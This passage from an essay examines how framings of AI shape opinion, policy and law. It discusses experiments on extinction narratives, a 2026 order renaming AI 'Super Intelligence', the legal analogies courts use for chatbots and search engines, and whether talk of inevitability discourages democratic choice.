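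Even a few such people can affect the result. The safety researchers, at most about ten people, rated the statement about turning AI off roughly 1.6 points lower than everyone else, and the one about overstated risks 1.7 points lower. These differences would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between the two ratings even if they were uncorrelated within each group.

An experiment could separate cause from effect, and Field ran a small one. Participants each read one of four short, randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, which Field takes as a sign that the worldviews are robust. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The texts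 also took less than five minutes to read, which makes them a weak test of views that people may have held for years.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

People who work on AI's present harms often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits one version of this complaint into two claims, that the talk increases hype and investment, and that these distract from harm AI is already doing. It argues that the first claim is doubtful because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. It also points out that more investment doesn't have to reduce attention to present harms.

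In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments between February and June 2024, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. A control group read nothing, and each of the other groups read five headlines with opening lines on a single theme, which was either AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

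The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 rise could easily be chance after allowing for the number of hypotheses tested.

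In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after the same correction. When Hoes and Gilardi measured this again in the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference well within what chance could produce. Participants in that experiment thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

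This is good evidence against the idea that one worry crowds out another in a reader's mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is much weaker evidence about institutions, because funding, expertise and regulators' attention are limited in a way that worry may not be. For example, a parliamentary committee that has time for ten hearings a year and gives four to superintelligence has six left for everything else, even if its members are as concerned about discrimination as before.

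Concern is also different from support for a policy. The second experiment included questions about AI policies, but the article concentrates on how capable people thought AI was of causing each outcome, and how likely and serious they thought that outcome would be. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also looked at concern when they tested messages for campaigners. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health worked better. But a voter who worries about jobs may want retraining schemes and have no opinion on testing frontier models, so the message that alarms people most may not win support for the policy a campaigner wants.

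A 2011 experiment on crime, which Maas cites in *AI is Like…*, tested more directly whether framing affects policy preferences. People who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Most people in both groups still preferred law and order, though the majority was smaller in the virus group. If metaphors for AI work similarly, they could change the result of a close vote but would rarely reverse a settled opinion.

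### A new name with the old definition

The White House evidently thinks names matter. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". A week earlier, he had said at the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk. Hindustan Times, which printed the order in full, described the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI. It cited a poll in which 71% of Americans wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

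A new adjective will probably have little effect. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five headlines about extinction moved opinion by about a quarter of a point. "Super" may also suggest danger as readily as promise. Trump himself said on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times, as Giella reported. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called the name "just marketing", and Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics who thinks it exaggerates what current systems can do.

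The order kept the legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. An agency therefore calls a program that recommends the cheapest supplier of pumps "Super Intelligence" in its letters, though nobody who holds the superintelligence perspective would call it that.

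Everyone's legal duties stayed the same because the statutory definition did not change, and only Congress can change it. Suppose an agency buys purchasing software under a contract that requires the seller to report any use of "artificial intelligence" as the statute defines it. The agency now calls the product SI, but the seller has to report the same things as before. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, adds that the order places no obligations on private companies and has no penalties.

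The Navy has adopted the new term and barred its staff from using the old one in any official capacity. It gave senior commanders 30 days to check websites and presentations for the old term. But according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*, the directive does not change existing statutory definitions, and the Navy will keep citing current defence laws as required until Congress amends them.

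Another provision of the order could have a larger effect. It gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and assess whether it should modify, widen or replace the definition of AI. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and it is unclear whether Kratsios delivered it on time. On 28 November, Trump wrote on social media that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. An SEC rule could apply to private companies in a way the September order does not, but Trump's post did not create one.

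If Congress adopted a new definition of AI, many existing rules could cover different products. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that contract requirements, reporting duties, grant programmes and agency guidance all rely on the present definition. The order's preamble describes frontier systems that do much more than imitate or automate human intelligence. If lawmakers wrote that idea into the definition and substituted the new term throughout federal law, the seller of purchasing software might no longer have to report anything. Rules that now cover AI in ordinary offices would apply only to the most capable models. A few lines of conforming amendments could therefore replace one picture of AI with another in federal law.

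A wider definition would bring in companies that have not been covered so far. Mondaq also suggests that the proposal could include language overriding state AI laws. If it did not, and states kept their own definitions, a company might have to check its product against each government's definition of AI.

Some states do not intend to adopt the federal government's new name for AI. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". In the order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*, he accuses Washington of using the name change to distract from its failure to deal with AI's risks. California's order creates no new rights or duties either.

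Federal agencies have mostly complied, though the old term still appears on their websites. Giella found a State Department page that introduced a project on AI supply chains as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times later on the page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list had "AI" in their descriptions. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would use the new term only for language models at or close to real superintelligence.

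"Super intelligence" will likely have two meanings in Washington. Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence is aimed at machines far beyond human ability, but under the order's definition it would also cover spam filters. Drafters can prevent this by defining their terms. If they don't, courts in many countries use a word's ordinary meaning, as *AI is Like…* notes, so a contract that refers to "super intelligence" without defining it might cover no existing product. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology* also warns companies that a federal document may be about artificial intelligence without using that term.

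The new term has not led to the strict controls and international agreements that people who expect superintelligence tend to favour. Kratsios used it at the UN Security Council in September while arguing against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. In November the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's work as protecting American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, which would be much the same job under the old name. The companies did sign the White House accord on the same day as the order, but a voluntary accord about frontier models would not have required the new term.

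### When a court needs a comparison

An analogy can matter more than a name, because judges use analogies when no definition settles a case, and the analogy they choose affects which body of law they apply. Suppose the purchasing system signs a contract for 10,000 pumps that nobody wanted. A judge who compares the system to a vending machine will probably make its owner pay, while one who compares it to an employee will ask whether the seller had good reason to believe it was authorised to sign.

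Maas's review (from 2023, according to Making Science Public's *ai metaphor studies an overview*, 2025) follows metaphors through five stages: invention, the study of a technology's effects, the political agenda, the framing of policy, and legislation and court rulings. In one of his examples, American courts in the mid-2000s tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials in disputes over censorship. A newspaper is free to choose what it prints, so this comparison helps a search company that has left out somebody's website. A comparison with a telephone company, which has to carry everyone's calls, would have helped the website's owner.

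Chatbots raise a similar question. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. If a chatbot is like a search engine, its developer might get some of that protection when the chatbot tells people something false and damaging, but if a court sees the chatbot as the author of its answers, the developer could be liable for them. *AI is Like…* points out that such liability could make many chatbots much less profitable, since language models sometimes invent facts. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided two cases about online platforms without settling how far the protection extends.

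It is hard to prove that an analogy produced a ruling. A judge who already thinks a search company should win can look for a comparison that lets it win, and lawyers do this openly. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Their opponents compared the programs to an inspector who measures every picture and keeps only the measurements. Both sides knew what result they wanted. Still, a ruling becomes a precedent, and later judges may follow its comparison without sharing the first judge's reasons for choosing it.

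Maas also gives cases where a metaphor may have influenced government spending. American military planners spoke of the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, which supported a larger military role in computer security and the creation of US Cyber Command. In the Soviet Union of the early 1950s, an anti-American campaign attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between human and machine, and the dominant view became that computers were only tools to think with. Research moved towards managing large systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then the United States was several years into a billion-dollar programme to build machines that think.

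The Soviet example is the closest historical parallel to the argument between tool and agent, and the picture of the computer as a tool probably did affect what scientists could work on. But politics came first, in a campaign against American ideas in general that also hit genetics and linguistics, so the picture may have been as much a result of the decision as a cause. The military, too, would presumably have been interested in hacking whatever it was called.

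### Does talk of inevitability take away people's choice?

The picture of general intelligence as inevitable is also open to a democratic objection. Citizens who keep hearing it may stop thinking of the technology as something they can vote on, and leave the decisions to the companies building it. If Mueller is right that such intelligence is a myth, their resignation would be pointless, but the objection does not depend on his being right, because people can also give up too early on influencing a technology that is real.

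Everyday wording may make it harder to see who is responsible for an AI system. According to Maas's review, describing AI as a black box can hide the human decisions behind a system and make it look impossible to change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives a similar warning about language that makes AI seem human, since organisations may exaggerate a system's independence and so obscure who designed and deployed it. For example, a bank that tells a customer "the AI turned you down" leaves out the manager who set the minimum score for borrowers.

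Dafoe's reply follows from the argument about competition that he made to 80,000 Hours. Military and economic rivalry limits people's choices whether or not anybody talks about it. For example, American warships, rather than public commentary, ended Japan's long refusal of firearms. On this account, people can regain some choice by changing the terms of the rivalry, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences. They are unlikely to try this if they refuse to admit that the pressure exists.

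This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a more hopeful vocabulary would be enough. It is weaker as a defence of the word "inevitable", because belief in a race can make the race worse, as Dafoe himself warned about AI developers. Likewise, a government that is certain its rival will build superintelligence has little reason to offer a treaty. The wording "this will happen unless the competitors agree to stop" describes the same pressure but leaves open the possibility of an agreement.

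Expecting superintelligence does not seem to make politicians or executives passive. Sanders called AI a national emergency in early December and wants Congress to act. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who thinks superintelligence is coming soon and recently urged leaders not to hand society over to it. But politicians and executives can do things that most citizens can't. Trippenbach and colleagues found that warnings of extinction have not kept the public engaged, which is closer to what the objection predicts, although they blame the fear of death and the lack of a personal connection, not a belief that the outcome is fixed.

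Researchers could test the objection directly with a survey experiment. They would tell half the participants that general intelligence is certain to arrive and the other half that its arrival depends on decisions not yet made, then ask everyone to sign a petition. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their measures, but they varied which risks people read about, not whether those risks were described as preventable.
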